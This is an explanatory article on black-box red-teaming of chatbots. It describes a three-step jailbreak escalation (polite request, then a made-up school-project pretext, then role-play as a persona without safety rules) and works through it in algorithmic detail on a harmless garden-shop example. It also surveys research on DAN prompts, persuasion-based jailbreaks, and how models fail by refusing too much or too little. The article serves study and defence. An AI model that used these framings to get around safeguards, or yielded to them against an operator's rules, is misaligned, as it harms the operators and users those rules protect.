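# Black-box red-teaming of chatbots: escalating from a polite request to a school-project pretext to role-play

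## What is black-box red-teaming, and what can the tester see?

Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave to find its weaknesses. With a chatbot, the tester writes messages and looks for a reply its makers would not want it to give. The practice began in US military simulations of the 1960s, which, according to *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024), were used to anticipate Soviet threats. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks published by the US standards agency NIST, defines red-teaming as "a structured testing effort, often adopting adversarial methods". CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, objects in *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean* that people use the word for every kind of AI testing, when it is a single phase of a broader process.

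A black-box red-teamer has access only to what an ordinary user can send and receive. The target is the chatbot under test, including any filters and instructions around its model. Suppose a bookshop tells its chatbot never to reveal how a novel ends. It does this in the system prompt, the hidden instructions that an operator gives the model before the user's first message. A customer asks who committed the murder in a detective story, and the chatbot declines, which is called a refusal. If the customer rewords the question and gets the murderer's name, the message that worked is a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to give what its safety rules should withhold. Real safety rules mostly cover more serious matters, but the same terms apply. A common way to look for a jailbreak is to ask politely, then mention a school project, then ask the chatbot to play a character.

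### Origins

Two papers from 2022 did much to shape how language models are tested. For the first, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic recruited 324 US crowdworkers and asked them to make an AI assistant behave badly in open-ended conversation. Most conversations lasted one to four turns, where a turn is one user message and the reply. The workers chose their own topics, decided what counted as harmful, and rated their own success from 0 to 4. The models they tested came in three sizes and four kinds and were assigned at random, and the workers did not know which they were talking to.

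The workers produced 38,961 attacks. Models that Anthropic had trained on human feedback to be helpful and harmless became harder to break as they grew larger, while the other three kinds of model showed no trend with size. Roughly 50 of the workers wrote about 80% of the attacks, so the collection reflects their habits more than its size suggests.

Human testers are slow and expensive. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), Perez, Huang and colleagues, working mainly at DeepMind, used a language model as the attacker. It wrote questions, a chatbot with 280 billion parameters answered them, and a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) flagged the offensive answers. The simplest version generated half a million questions, of which 18,444 (3.7%) drew an offensive reply. A version that rewarded the attacking model for offensive replies drew them more than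 40% of the time, but its questions varied much less because it kept repeating an approach that worked, and 78% of them contained the word "invisible". Developers have since built attackers for particular targets, and *GPT-Red* (2026) includes examples from a model trained to attack OpenAI's GPT-5.

The classifier in the DeepMind experiment was an early judge, the person or model that decides whether a reply counts as a failure of the target. Testers usually report the judge's decisions as an attack success rate, the share of test goals for which the judge finds at least one such failure. The rate depends on the choice of judge and the number of tries.

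### Levels of access

The crowdworkers and the DeepMind attacker both tested their targets from the outside, but other testers can see more. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) took the usual three levels of access from software testing and added another kind, access to information about how a system was developed.

| Access | What the tester can inspect | What it could add in the bookshop case |
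|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Own messages and the replies | Whether the murderer's name comes out |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probabilities of possible next words | How close a refusal came to being an answer |
| White-box | The whole model: its weights (the numbers it learned in training), its internal activity and the means to retrain it | Which internal signals accompany a refusal |
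| Outside-the-box | Training data, source code, deployment details, the developer's own test results | What the shop's instructions and filters are |

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points out that the first three levels of access are cumulative. The fourth is separate, so a tester could read every document about a chatbot and still have no access to its weights.

Writers use "grey-box" in different ways. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses it for an investigator who has a deployed chatbot's logs and system prompt but not the model inside it. In that sense, the bookshop would be a grey-box investigator of its own chatbot, though it might never see next-word probabilities. Vassilev and colleagues instead classify attackers by what they know, and their example of a grey-box attacker is one who knows a model's architecture but not its parameters.

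Black-box testers do not all have the same access. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) use the term "black-box" to include evaluators who query a model before release, sometimes with the refusals trained out and the classifiers switched off. A member of the public gets the released product with all its safeguards on. Charnock and colleagues warn that these safeguards can hide what the model is able to do, and that message limits may leave a tester with too few messages for sound statistics.

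Vassilev and colleagues call black-box attacks the most practical kind, since they need only the interfaces that everybody uses. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) adds that the results are faithful to how the system would behave in practice, and treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. Casper and colleagues argue that there are far too many possible inputs to cover, so testers rely on hunches about which ones matter, and that nobody can study the parts of a system separately from outside. The two positions are compatible. If a chatbot leaks an ending, the tester has found a real leak even without knowing its cause. A run of refusals is much weaker evidence of how the chatbot would respond to messages that nobody sent.

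### The layers of a deployed chatbot

Following a user's message through the system shows the parts that Casper and colleagues have in mind. An input filter may check the message first. The model then receives it with the system prompt and the conversation so far, and writes a reply shaped by its training. An output filter may check the reply before or while the user reads it. The system also includes rules about accounts and monitoring across many conversations.

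Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes such an arrangement for Claude. The company trains the model to decline some requests and to handle sensitive subjects with care. Classifiers, also versions of Claude, monitor conversations as they happen. When one detects a likely attempt to produce spam, for instance, the company can automatically add instructions to the system prompt to steer the reply, and in a narrow set of cases it can stop the reply. It can also warn users or close their accounts over patterns of violations. Its monitoring systems also summarize individual interactions to catch misuse that is visible only across many of them.

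Other companies use similar layers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes xAI's plans to combine safety training with classifiers on inputs or outputs. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that Google's cloud service lets customers adjust filters for four categories of harm, but that the weights and thresholds of Google's classifiers remain proprietary. OpenAI's kit for building agents supports input and output checks and leaves the rules to the application's developer. Two chatbots built on the same model can therefore behave differently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term defence-in-depth for layering in which other safeguards remain if one fails.

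A black-box tester sees only the combined output of the model, its instructions and any filters. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* distinguishes three ways a request can fail: a classifier stops the reply while the model is writing it, the input fails a validation check and produces an error, or the model itself declines in ordinary text. Developers who reach the model through its programming interface (API) get some help in telling these apart. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a classifier refusal arrives with a label that names the policy area. Developers can also have a different model answer the blocked request, and Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide* describes an automatic version that marks the reply to show the switch. A tester at a chat window may have only the text. When the bookshop's chatbot declines to name the murderer, the cause could be the shop's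 instructions, a spoiler filter or a habit from training, and the apology on the screen could be the same in each case.

### A conversation in symbols

Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, a benchmark for attacks that extend over several turns, write a conversation in a compact form. At turn t the tester sends a message qₜ, and the target returns a reply rₜ:

rₜ = M(qₜ | Hₜ₋₁)

M is the target, and the upright bar means "given". Hₜ₋₁ is the history of earlier messages and their replies, from (q₁, r₁) to (qₜ₋₁, rₜ₋₁). The history is empty at the first turn, and after each reply the new pair (qₜ, rₜ) is added to Hₜ₋₁ to form Hₜ. The tester can see every message and reply in the history. According to Zhang and colleagues, the tester cannot access the model's parameters, its internal states and raw output scores, the safety classifiers or the system prompt.

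For a deployed chatbot, M has to stand for all the layers together. An added instruction or a substitute model can change M between turns. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that, over weeks, updates to the model or the prompt can change behaviour even when the rest of the application stays fixed.

The chatbot's reply also depends partly on chance. Kour, Zwerdling and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Straightforward Conversational Red-Teaming*, model the reply as a sample from a probability distribution. With the usual settings, a chatbot can refuse a message on one occasion and answer the same message, after the same history, on another.

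The history matters because a language model writes each reply as a continuation of the conversation so far, including its own earlier replies. If the customer opens by asking for the murderer's name, the model has only the system prompt and that question to work from. If the customer asks the same question in the same words after three exchanges about the clues, the suspects and the detective's method, it looks like the next step in a literary discussion. Zhang and colleagues add that many safety mechanisms work best when the harmful intent is explicit and contained in a single turn.

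Kour and colleagues tested whether conversation history alone can make a chatbot's replies more harmful. They asked four models a forbidden question, then answered every reply with the same sentence, which said the reply was not quite what they needed and asked for another. A judge model scored the replies from 1 (least harmful) to 5. For Mixtral, the worst score in each five-turn conversation averaged 1.46, compared with 1.21 when the question was asked alone. For the smaller of two Llama 2 models, the averages were 1.07 and 1.02. The effect is small, and the worst of five scores can never be lower than the first. But the researchers set the models to pick the most likely next word every time, which leaves little room for chance, and the repeated sentence contained no new argument.

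The model's own earlier replies can also influence later ones. In the dialogues that Perez and colleagues generated, offensive replies tended to lead to more offensive replies later. Starting a new chat clears the visible history and removes this influence, which can help or hinder the tester, but it does not clear whatever the operator has recorded about the account.

### What the replies give away

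A black-box tester can still learn a good deal from a chatbot's replies, including the wording of its refusals. If the bookshop's chatbot says that it cannot discuss endings, the customer learns which part of the question led to the refusal and can reword it. A stock apology reveals less, but may point to a filter or a script. These are clues to follow up, because the stated reason for a refusal is also chatbot output and may not be the real one. Casper and colleagues caution that black-box methods of explaining a system's behaviour are often unreliable.

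Partial answers show roughly where the limit lies. If a chatbot lists a mystery novel's suspects and explains the false trails but won't reveal the last chapter, the tester can locate the limit quite precisely. If it offers to discuss the book's themes instead, the tester learns that this related subject is open and can start the next message from there. Kour and colleagues note that their scoring gave a canned refusal full marks for safety, even though a good assistant would try to guide the user somewhere more useful. That guidance would also give a tester more information than a canned refusal.

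The tester can also compare replies to repeated attempts. Ganguli and colleagues showed crowdworkers two replies at every turn, partly because the output varies by chance and a second sample doubles the opportunities to catch a failure. A tester who sees only one reply at a time can send the same message in several new chats. Five refusals out of five suggest a fairly firm rule, while four refusals and one answer suggest a rule that holds most of the time. This variation can mislead a tester who rewords a refused message and gets an answer, because the original wording might also have worked on a second try.

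## How does the three-step escalation work, and how common is it?

The clearest written account of the three-step escalation is *Jailbreak*, an undated page in the documentation for an automated red-teamer from Mend.io, which sells application-security software. The page's screenshots appear to date from July 2025. This black-box tool works from the chatbot's public description, the language the chatbot uses and the full conversation history. It first sends a polite, neutral request. If the chatbot declines, the tool presents the task as necessary for a made-up school project or academic assignment. If the chatbot declines again, the tool prompts it to adopt a persona free of the usual ethical guidelines and safety restrictions. Throughout, the tool adapts its wording to the chatbot's replies.

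Mend.io wrote this sequence for an unusual setting in which the request is text inside an image, intended to trigger a jailbreak, and the red-teamer never sees that text. The red-teamer has to persuade the chatbot to carry out the request without knowing what it is. This may be why the three approaches are so general, since a polite request, a school project or a persona can accompany almost any task. The red-teamer can recognise a refusal, but only a judge with access to the text can tell whether a willing reply carried out the request.

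### The escalation as an algorithm

A tester can use the same sequence for a typed request, this time knowing the goal. The goal stays fixed while the tester changes the framing, which is the purpose, setting or identity that surrounds the request. Mend.io leaves some details open, including how many rewordings each framing gets. One way to fill them in is:

1. Choose a goal and decide what reply would meet it. Set an attempt budget, which is how many turns, retries and restarts the tester may use for that goal.
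2. Begin with the polite request as the current framing.
3. Send a message in the current framing and read the reply.
4. Classify the reply as a refusal, a partial answer or compliance.
5. After compliance, stop and record a success.
6. After a partial answer, keep the framing and reword the request. After a refusal, move up to the next framing, unless the refusal contains a clue that makes another wording worth trying.
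7. If the budget has run out, or role-play has failed and no framing remains, stop and record a failure to break the rule. Otherwise send the next message.

In the notation for a conversation, the tester's message at turn t is

qₜ = A(g, kₜ, Hₜ₋₁)

A is the tester's method of writing messages, g is the goal, and Hₜ₋₁ is the history so far. kₜ is the current framing (1 for the polite request, 2 for the school project and 3 for role-play). The goal has no turn subscript because it never changes. kₜ stays the same when the tester rewords a message and goes up by one when the tester moves to the next framing.

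Mend.io points out that a chatbot may attach warnings to a reply that still contains the prohibited content, so a tester classifying the reply has to look at what it provides as well as its tone. Another page of the documentation, *Strategy*, describes a max_retries setting that caps the number of retries. With two retries after the first message, a tester can try each of the three framings once but can't reword any of them.

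### A worked example

Suppose an online garden shop instructs its chatbot to discuss only orders, and a tester wants it to write a 300-word essay on the history of the lawnmower. The essay would be harmless, but the shop still has reasons to prefer a refusal. Mend.io's page *Intentional Misuse* mentions the cost of answering requests outside a chatbot's purpose and the risk of misleading answers on subjects its developers did not prepare it for.

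The tester begins by politely asking for the essay. The chatbot apologises and offers to track a delivery. The polite request tests whether the restriction holds when the user gives no reason to relax it. If the chatbot had written the essay, the shop would know that its instruction had little effect, and the tester would not need a pretext.

The tester then says the essay is for a school project. The chatbot declines to write it but adds two sentences about early mowers. Because this is a partial answer, the tester keeps the pretext and asks for a longer version, and the chatbot goes back to offering help with orders. This step tests how much a stated purpose affects the chatbot's replies. The shop's rule restricts the subject and has no exception for homework, so the pretext should make no difference, but the chatbot gives two sentences that it didn't give in response to the polite request.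 Under some other rules, a purpose can be a good reason to answer differently, which makes a change in the reply harder to interpret.

Finally, the tester asks the chatbot to play a retired gardener who enjoys explaining old machines to visitors. The chatbot writes the essay in the gardener's voice, and the tester records a success. Role-play tests whether the chatbot keeps the identity the shop assigned it. A chatbot with a stable identity could decline the part or play a gardener who talks only about orders.

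The tester has found a way past the rule but does not yet know which part of the conversation mattered. The school project and the two sentences about mowers were still in the chat history when the gardener role-play began. The role-play might have worked just as well in a new chat, and so might a second polite request.

### Mend.io's other strategies

Mend.io's red-teamer can pursue a fixed task in other ways, which differ mainly in which parts of earlier attempts are visible to the target and in what changes between attempts.

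| Approach | Can the target see earlier attempts? | What changes between attempts | In the garden shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-step escalation | Yes | The framing, from politeness to a school project to role-play | The requests described above |
| Standalone retries | No | The whole message, in light of the last reply | Each request for the essay opens a new chat |
| Persistence | Yes | The justification, which the red-teamer ties to the chatbot's own subject | The essay becomes background reading for a customer who has ordered a mower |
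| Bare repeat | Yes | The framing disappears | The gardener role fails, and a plain request for the essay follows |

Standalone retries suit a target without memory. The red-teamer uses the record of past attempts, including the last reply, to write a better message qₜ, but sends it in a new conversation. The target's history is therefore empty at every attempt, so each message has to contain the entire scenario. If the target writes the essay, the red-teamer has a single message that somebody else could try in a new chat. A success reached by persisting in one conversation is harder to pass on, because it may depend on everything that came before.

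In the persistent version, the red-teamer must never complete the task itself, because that could produce a false success. For example, if the red-teamer pastes in a finished essay on lawnmowers and the chatbot corrects a comma, the red-teamer has written the essay. Mend.io labels one of its persistent red-teamers "Polite", but the description contains nothing about manners and is nearly the same as that of another red-teamer on the same page. The label alone is weak evidence that a polite request comes first.

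The bare repeat almost reverses the three-step escalation. Mend.io uses it for questions that a chatbot should refuse. The red-teamer starts by wrapping the question in role-play or instructions to ignore the rules. If that fails, it sends the question alone, in case the earlier message has weakened the chatbot's safeguards. If the chatbot then answers, it is hard to tell why, because the red-teamer never tried the plain question in a fresh conversation, where the chatbot might have answered it anyway.

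So even within one company's product, a tester may start with the plain request or end with it. The company's newer documentation, *Mend AI Red-Teaming*, has screenshots from 2026 and does not describe the three-step escalation. It lists direct prompts, jailbreaks, a systematic search through many possible attacks, and gradual escalation over several turns. *Manage Red Teaming via Mend CLI* still includes tests for jailbreaks and intentional misuse but gives little more than their names. The company also asks customers of the newer product to describe what their application does, and the sample description includes the rules of an imaginary chatbot. A red-teamer with that description would know more about the chatbot than an ordinary user does.

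### How common are the framings?

Less than six weeks after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, someone posted a role-play prompt on Reddit telling it to become DAN, short for "do anything now", a character who did not have to follow ChatGPT's rules. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, collected 15,140 prompts from Reddit, Discord, websites and existing datasets, and identified 1,405 of them as jailbreaks. The original DAN prompt and its close variants were the earliest and most widely spread group. *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* (2023) also reports that pretending, typically by assigning ChatGPT a role, was the most common type of jailbreak. The 448 prompts in *Don't Listen To Me* (2024) include role-play and a separate "Research and Testing" pattern, which presents the request as a study of what language models can do, a pretext similar to a school project.

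These jailbreak collections are little help in judging how often people start with a plain request. People share prompts whose wording they think is special, so a polite question would rarely appear.

Records of whole conversations are more informative. For *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) asked experienced red-teamers to attack several specially defended models through a chat interface. They published 537 successful conversations, with an average of 5.4 prompts each. Their list of tactics, developed over dozens of commercial projects, includes direct requests, claims of a beneficial purpose such as education, and role-play with a persona. Professional red-teamers therefore knew all three parts of the escalation by 2024.

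In *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues gave 48 master's students at Sapienza University of Rome two hours each to attack Minerva, a small language model trained on Italian and English. The researchers labelled the techniques in each of the 1,364 resulting conversations. Impersonation and fictional scenarios, a family that includes both role-play and innocent pretexts, appeared in 696 conversations (51%). Students used an innocent pretext, such as academic research, by itself more often than any other technique (51 times), and 36 students used it. When students combined techniques, they used role-play most often (331 times, compared with 240 for an innocent pretext). In 110 conversations (8%), they used no technique.

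One of the students' tasks, like the garden shop example, was to get past an arbitrary restriction in the system prompt. They succeeded at it 48% of the time, compared with about 14% across all tasks. The students took the same course and worked in groups, so their choice of techniques may partly reflect shared habits. Minerva is also much smaller than the models behind the leading chatbots.

Automated attackers use similar framings. *ARES* (2026) lists twelve tactics for its red-teamer, including educational framing, role-playing and persistence. Watchdog groups have used a presentation as a pretext when testing real chatbots. But a framing can stay popular after it stops working well. In *Anyone Can Jailbreak*, Mustafa, Ye and colleagues (2025) treat role-play and academic or expert framing as separate categories. They report that recent versions of most models refused academic framing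 outright, while role-play still succeeded despite significant fixes.

Honest users also explain themselves and try again. *Useless but Safe?* (Zheng, Morgan and colleagues, 2026) simulated users whose first question looked harmful but whose purpose was innocent. After an unhelpful reply, a simulated user might explain the purpose, ask again with the purpose included, reword the question without adding anything, or complain about the refusal. One sample explanation was a class on social media marketing. The 14 models supplied 37.0% to 75.2% of the harmless information users needed when the users clarified their purpose, compared with 15.3% to 49.6% without any clarification.

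Ordinary users also reword requests. According to *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), 26.5% of user messages in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, were new attempts at an earlier request with feedback on the reply, and another 4.8% were new attempts without feedback. These figures cover all kinds of dissatisfaction and do not separate out refusals. Still, a company cannot assume that a user who rewords a request and mentions a course is an attacker.

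### How common is the order?

There is much less evidence that testers use these framings in Mend.io's order. Shen and colleagues collected single messages, which don't show what people tried first. The conversations from Li and colleagues might show this, but the red-teamers labelled each one with a single dominant tactic, and the published set contains only successes. The red-teamers' comments suggest that they could also return to an earlier point in a conversation and continue from there. If so, some refused requests may be missing from the published conversations.

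Those comments offer a little support for starting with a direct request. One red-teamer, discussing a particular defence, advised that "Direct requests are worth trying before resorting to more roundabout methods." Another, describing a different defence, put direct requests among the tactics that were "pretty much unusable". These testers seem to have chosen their opening to suit the target.

Interviews also suggest that a fixed three-step routine would be unusual among people who try to make language models fail, although an automated red-teamer could follow one easily. Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2025) interviewed dozens of these people for *Summon a demon and bind it* and described the activity as depending on teamwork and an "alchemist mindset". An earlier version of the study, *Summon a Demon and Bind it* (2023), notes that their approaches were rarely as systematic or detailed as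 a military strategy.

Written instructions vary just as much. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 38 manual red-teaming exercises and 190 works on automated methods. The instructions ranged from a single sentence to more than 500 words. Some included complete example attacks, while others let the tester choose the method. The review identifies thirteen ways in which instructions differ, and the order of tactics is not one of them. A review of this size would probably have found a standard sequence if the field had one. However, it could cover only public material, and some organisations withhold their instructions to prevent misuse.

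A few tests record what happened after a refusal. *ADVERSA* (2026) reports 15 conversations of up to ten rounds, in which the attacker succeeded four times. Three successes came on the first message, which already contained a framing. In the fourth, the target refused at first, but the attacker succeeded after presenting the request as a security-awareness exercise. That conversation resembles the move from a plain request to one with an innocent stated purpose, but it is only one case.

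The security company SentinelOne describes a test of a government's educational chatbot in which direct commands, role-play and a teacher's pretext all failed. SentinelOne lists role-play before the pretext, the reverse of Mend.io's order, although the list may not be chronological. The student conversations in Rome could be better evidence, since they include failures as well as successes. Giarrusso and colleagues have so far counted which techniques appear in each conversation, and they plan a second challenge with longer conversations to study how attacks develop.

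## Why can a stated purpose or a role change the answer?

People often have good reason to answer the same question differently for different purposes. A bookseller might not reveal the end of a detective story to a customer who wants holiday reading, but might discuss it freely with a teacher who is setting an exam on the book. A bookshop could reasonably want its chatbot to do the same. But the chatbot has only the customer's word to go on, and a customer who isn't a teacher can type exactly what a teacher would.

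The value of such a claim depends on who tends to make it. Suppose that 50% of the customers with a good reason to know an ending mention a class, and that 10% of the other customers falsely do so too. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, then gives

odds of a good reason after the claim = odds before the claim × (0.50 ÷ 0.10)

The claim multiplies the odds by five. If people learn that it works and 50% of the other customers start making it, the claim becomes equally common in both groups, so the multiplier falls to one and the claim carries no information. The harm from a mistake also matters. A spoiled ending does little damage, so a weak claim may be enough. With dangerous instructions, a small share of liars could do more harm than the honest majority gains.

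### Rules that depend on purpose

Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for its models, purpose matters for only some content. The October 2025 version allows gore in educational, medical or historical contexts. It makes no such exception for detailed instructions that could cause serious harm, although a model may translate or summarise text the user already has. A history project could therefore justify describing a battlefield injury, but not explaining step by step how to make a weapon.

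A stated purpose can also turn an acceptable question into one the model should refuse. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for the volume of a spherical bomb of a certain size, and the model should do the geometry. In another, the user says they want to build the bomb and need to know how much explosive to buy. The model should refuse to calculate the same volume, because OpenAI regards helping as an implicit endorsement of the plan. When the user's intent is unclear and no other rule forbids an answer, the model should assume good intentions. It should never ask about intent to decide whether to help. Under these rules, a tester can sometimes get a different answer by leaving out a bad purpose, without inventing a good one.

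Some of the rules are designed with false claims in mind. A model may give general arguments for a political candidate but may not tailor persuasion to a particular person, even if the user claims to be that person and asks to be persuaded. OpenAI notes that otherwise anyone could get around the rule by pretending to be the person they wanted to manipulate.

Roles can also legitimately change an answer. OpenAI ranks instructions from highest to lowest authority: its fixed rules, its adjustable system rules, instructions from developers such as the garden shop, instructions from users, and default guidelines that the context can override. A user's request to talk like a realistic pirate overrides the default against swearing. But a request to play a retired gardener doesn't override the shop's instruction to discuss only orders, because the shop outranks its customers.

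| Rule | Framing | What the chatbot then does | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid swearing by default | A realistic pirate | Swears in character | Correct |
| Avoid gore outside suitable contexts | A history lesson | Describes an injury factually | Correct |
| Discuss only orders | A school project | Writes the lawnmower essay | Failure |
| Give no detailed dangerous instructions | A history lesson | Gives a general account without the steps | Correct |
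| Give no detailed dangerous instructions | A history lesson | Gives the steps | Failure |

A changed answer is a failure if it contains something that a rule prohibits sharing for any purpose, or that this user has no authority to unlock. If the rule allows an exception, a chatbot that answers based on a plausible lie has still followed the rule, and any resulting harm is a reason to reconsider it. A black-box tester often can't see the operator's rules and may have to guess whether there is an exception.

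Chatbots also do not always follow their published rules, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the *Model Spec*. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the company revised the document in August 2026 and removed outdated guidance for models that did not reason before answering, so some of the October wording may have changed.

A school pretext may even make a chatbot more cautious. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) introduced principles for ChatGPT users aged 13 to 17. SQ Magazine reports that the resulting limits on riskier subjects also cover prompts with a fictional or educational framing. If the system takes a mention of school as a sign that the user is a teenager, the tester could get a stricter answer than someone who gives no reason.

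### From judging the request to judging the answer

OpenAI's earlier models learned to answer or refuse requests largely by the intent that the wording suggested. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) show how this could go wrong by asking OpenAI's o3 model for the same technical information about pyrotechnics in two ways. The model answered fully when the request resembled an engineering exercise and refused when the wording was slightly blunter. Neither version mentioned a school project, but the first could easily have come from a physics class.

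The researchers, who work at OpenAI, trained GPT-5 with an approach called safe completions. The model tries to be as helpful as it can without giving an unsafe answer. During reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and receives a score for each reply, the score is

r = h × s

Here h is the reply's helpfulness and s is its safety, both on a scale from 0 to 1. A reply can earn helpfulness by doing what the user asked or by offering a useful alternative. Because the two numbers are multiplied together, a seriously unsafe reply scores zero however helpful it is. With made-up numbers, and treating the bookshop's rule about endings as the safety policy, the scores could look like this:

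| Reply to a request for the murderer's name | h | s | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the murderer | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Apologises and stops | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Discusses the clues without giving the name | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

If the customer adds that the question is for a school essay, naming the murderer still scores zero, unless the policy has an exception for essays. The stated purpose can still affect h and s, because the graders that produce them receive both the user's message and the reply. The policy also requires the model to refuse a user who clearly intends harm, even if the information is general enough to give to someone else.

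Yuan and colleagues compared GPT-5's reasoning version with o3 on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. GPT-5 gave safe replies more often, by 9 percentage points on "dual-use" prompts, which look legitimate but could serve a harmful purpose, and by 10 points on malicious ones. The two models differ in many other ways, so the researchers also trained a pair of smaller models that differed only in their safety training. In that comparison, safe completions made replies to dual-use prompts safer and left safety on malicious prompts about the same. Human reviewers rated 90% of the safe-completion model's replies as safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model. The gain in helpfulness was much clearer, with reviewers finding the safe-completion model's reply more helpful 53% of the time and the other model's 30% of the time, and rating the rest as ties.

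The new models' unsafe replies tended to be less harmful. In a test of 620 prompts related to biological risks, an automated grader rated 14.7% of the GPT-5 model's unsafe replies as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

These tests used prompts sampled from ordinary traffic, not a tester who changes approach after each refusal. Yuan and colleagues do discuss such testers, and describe coursework as a common pretext that attackers use to move from a general discussion to practical details. A model trained on safe completions will often give that general discussion freely, so a tester may see more partial answers and fewer plain refusals. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a similar shift elsewhere in the field, from bare refusals to safe replies that give reasons and offer alternatives.

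### Competing objectives and failed generalisation

Alexander Wei, Nika Haghtalab and Jacob Steinhardt proposed two influential explanations of jailbreaks in *Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?* (2023). The first is competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text convincingly, follow instructions and be safe, and a jailbreak sets the first two aims against the third. The second is that safety training fails to generalise. A model learns its abilities from an enormous range of text but learns when to refuse from a much narrower set of examples, so it may understand a request in an unusual form, such as a code, without recognising that it should refuse.

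Both explanations could apply to a school project. The model has learned to explain things fully to students, and that habit may compete with the rule against answering. Or there may be no conflict, because a model that learned to refuse mainly from blunt requests may treat a forbidden question that resembles homework like the many homework questions it learned to answer.

In role-play, the rule competes with both the instruction to stay in character and the model's tendency to continue a text in its opening style. A polite refusal from a rebellious character would be an odd continuation. Generalisation could also fail if the model learned to refuse in its usual assistant voice and saw few examples of a pirate or a retired gardener turning down a request.

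The two explanations suggest different remedies. If the model's objectives compete, it needs a clear order of priority, such as OpenAI's ranking of instructions. If safety training fails to generalise, it needs to cover a wider variety of requests or focus more on the answer.

The o3 example looks more like a failure of generalisation. In the published extracts from the model's reasoning, the safety policy appears only in response to the blunter request. With the other wording, the model starts working on the question as a design problem. The extracts are short and come from a single pair of prompts, so they can't rule out a conflict elsewhere in the reasoning.

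In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) reviews white-box studies in which refusal depended on a single direction in a model's internal activity, separate from the model's assessment of harm. Rewording a request without changing its content could also affect refusal. In principle, a pretext could therefore prevent a refusal without changing the model's internal assessment of harm. A black-box tester would see only the changed answer and could not tell whether this had happened or the model had come to regard the request as harmless.

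### Does persuasion work on chatbots?

A school pretext is also an attempt at persuasion. *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them* (Zeng, Lin and colleagues, 2024) draws on research from psychology, marketing and other fields to list 40 persuasion techniques in 13 groups. They include expert endorsement, compliments, time pressure and misrepresentation, which would cover an invented school project. The researchers trained a language model to rewrite harmful requests with these techniques. Within ten tries, the rewritten requests succeeded more than 92% of the time against GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a small Llama 2 model. A reply counted as a success only if a GPT-4 judge gave it the highest harm score. But the researchers had trained the rewriting model on prompts that had already worked, and all three targets are now old.

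A later experiment gives a better estimate of what persuasion adds. In *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) tested seven principles from the psychologist Robert Cialdini, a co-author of the study. For each principle, they wrote a prompt that used it and a control prompt of similar length, tone and context that did not. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash how to make six regulated substances, running each combination of model, substance and prompt 500 times, for a total of 126,000 conversations. A judge model rated each reply as no, partial or full compliance.

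Average compliance rose from 35.3% with the control prompts to 51.3% with persuasion.

| Principle | What it appeals to | Control | With persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Deference to an expert | 25% | 35% |
| Commitment | Consistency with an earlier action | 47% | 83% |
| Liking | Praise or similarity | 19% | 26% |
| Reciprocity | A favour to return | 24% | 31% |
| Scarcity | Limited time or supply | 54% | 63% |
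| Social proof | What other people do | 57% | 76% |
| Unity | A shared identity | 23% | 45% |

Commitment, which Meincke and colleagues tested by making an easier request first, had the largest effect. All 21 combinations of model and principle showed an increase, and 19 of the increases were statistically significant. The researchers warn against treating the results as a general ranking, because a principle's effect depended heavily on its wording.

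Compliance with the control prompts ranged from 19% to 57%, although they contained none of the principles and covered the same models and substances. That 38-point difference is larger than the effect of any principle in the table. The control prompt with the highest rate placed the request in a university course, which may be a sign that academic pretexts increase compliance. However, its phrasing also differed from that of the other control prompts, so the effect of the setting cannot be isolated.

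After a pilot study, the researchers chose substances that the models refused to help with only some of the time. This made any effect of persuasion easier to detect, but the average increase of 16 points may not apply to requests that a model always refuses.

The newer models resisted persuasion better than an older one. In *Call Me A Jerk* (2025), a preliminary study by the same group, persuasion roughly doubled GPT-4o mini's compliance, from about 33% to 72%. The tasks may explain some of the difference between the models, since the earlier study included an easier request, to insult the user. The newer models also reasoned before they answered, and in that reasoning they sometimes identified flattery as an attempt at persuasion.

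### Indirect questions and requests to learn

A pretext gives a reason for a request, but a tester can also turn the request itself into a question that a curious learner might ask. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this with 50 harmful requests in *A Simple and Efficient Learning-Style Prompting for LLM Jailbreaking*, sometimes adding a brief signal that the situation was hypothetical. They had noticed that chatbots sometimes refuse a request and then offer to answer a curious user's related questions.

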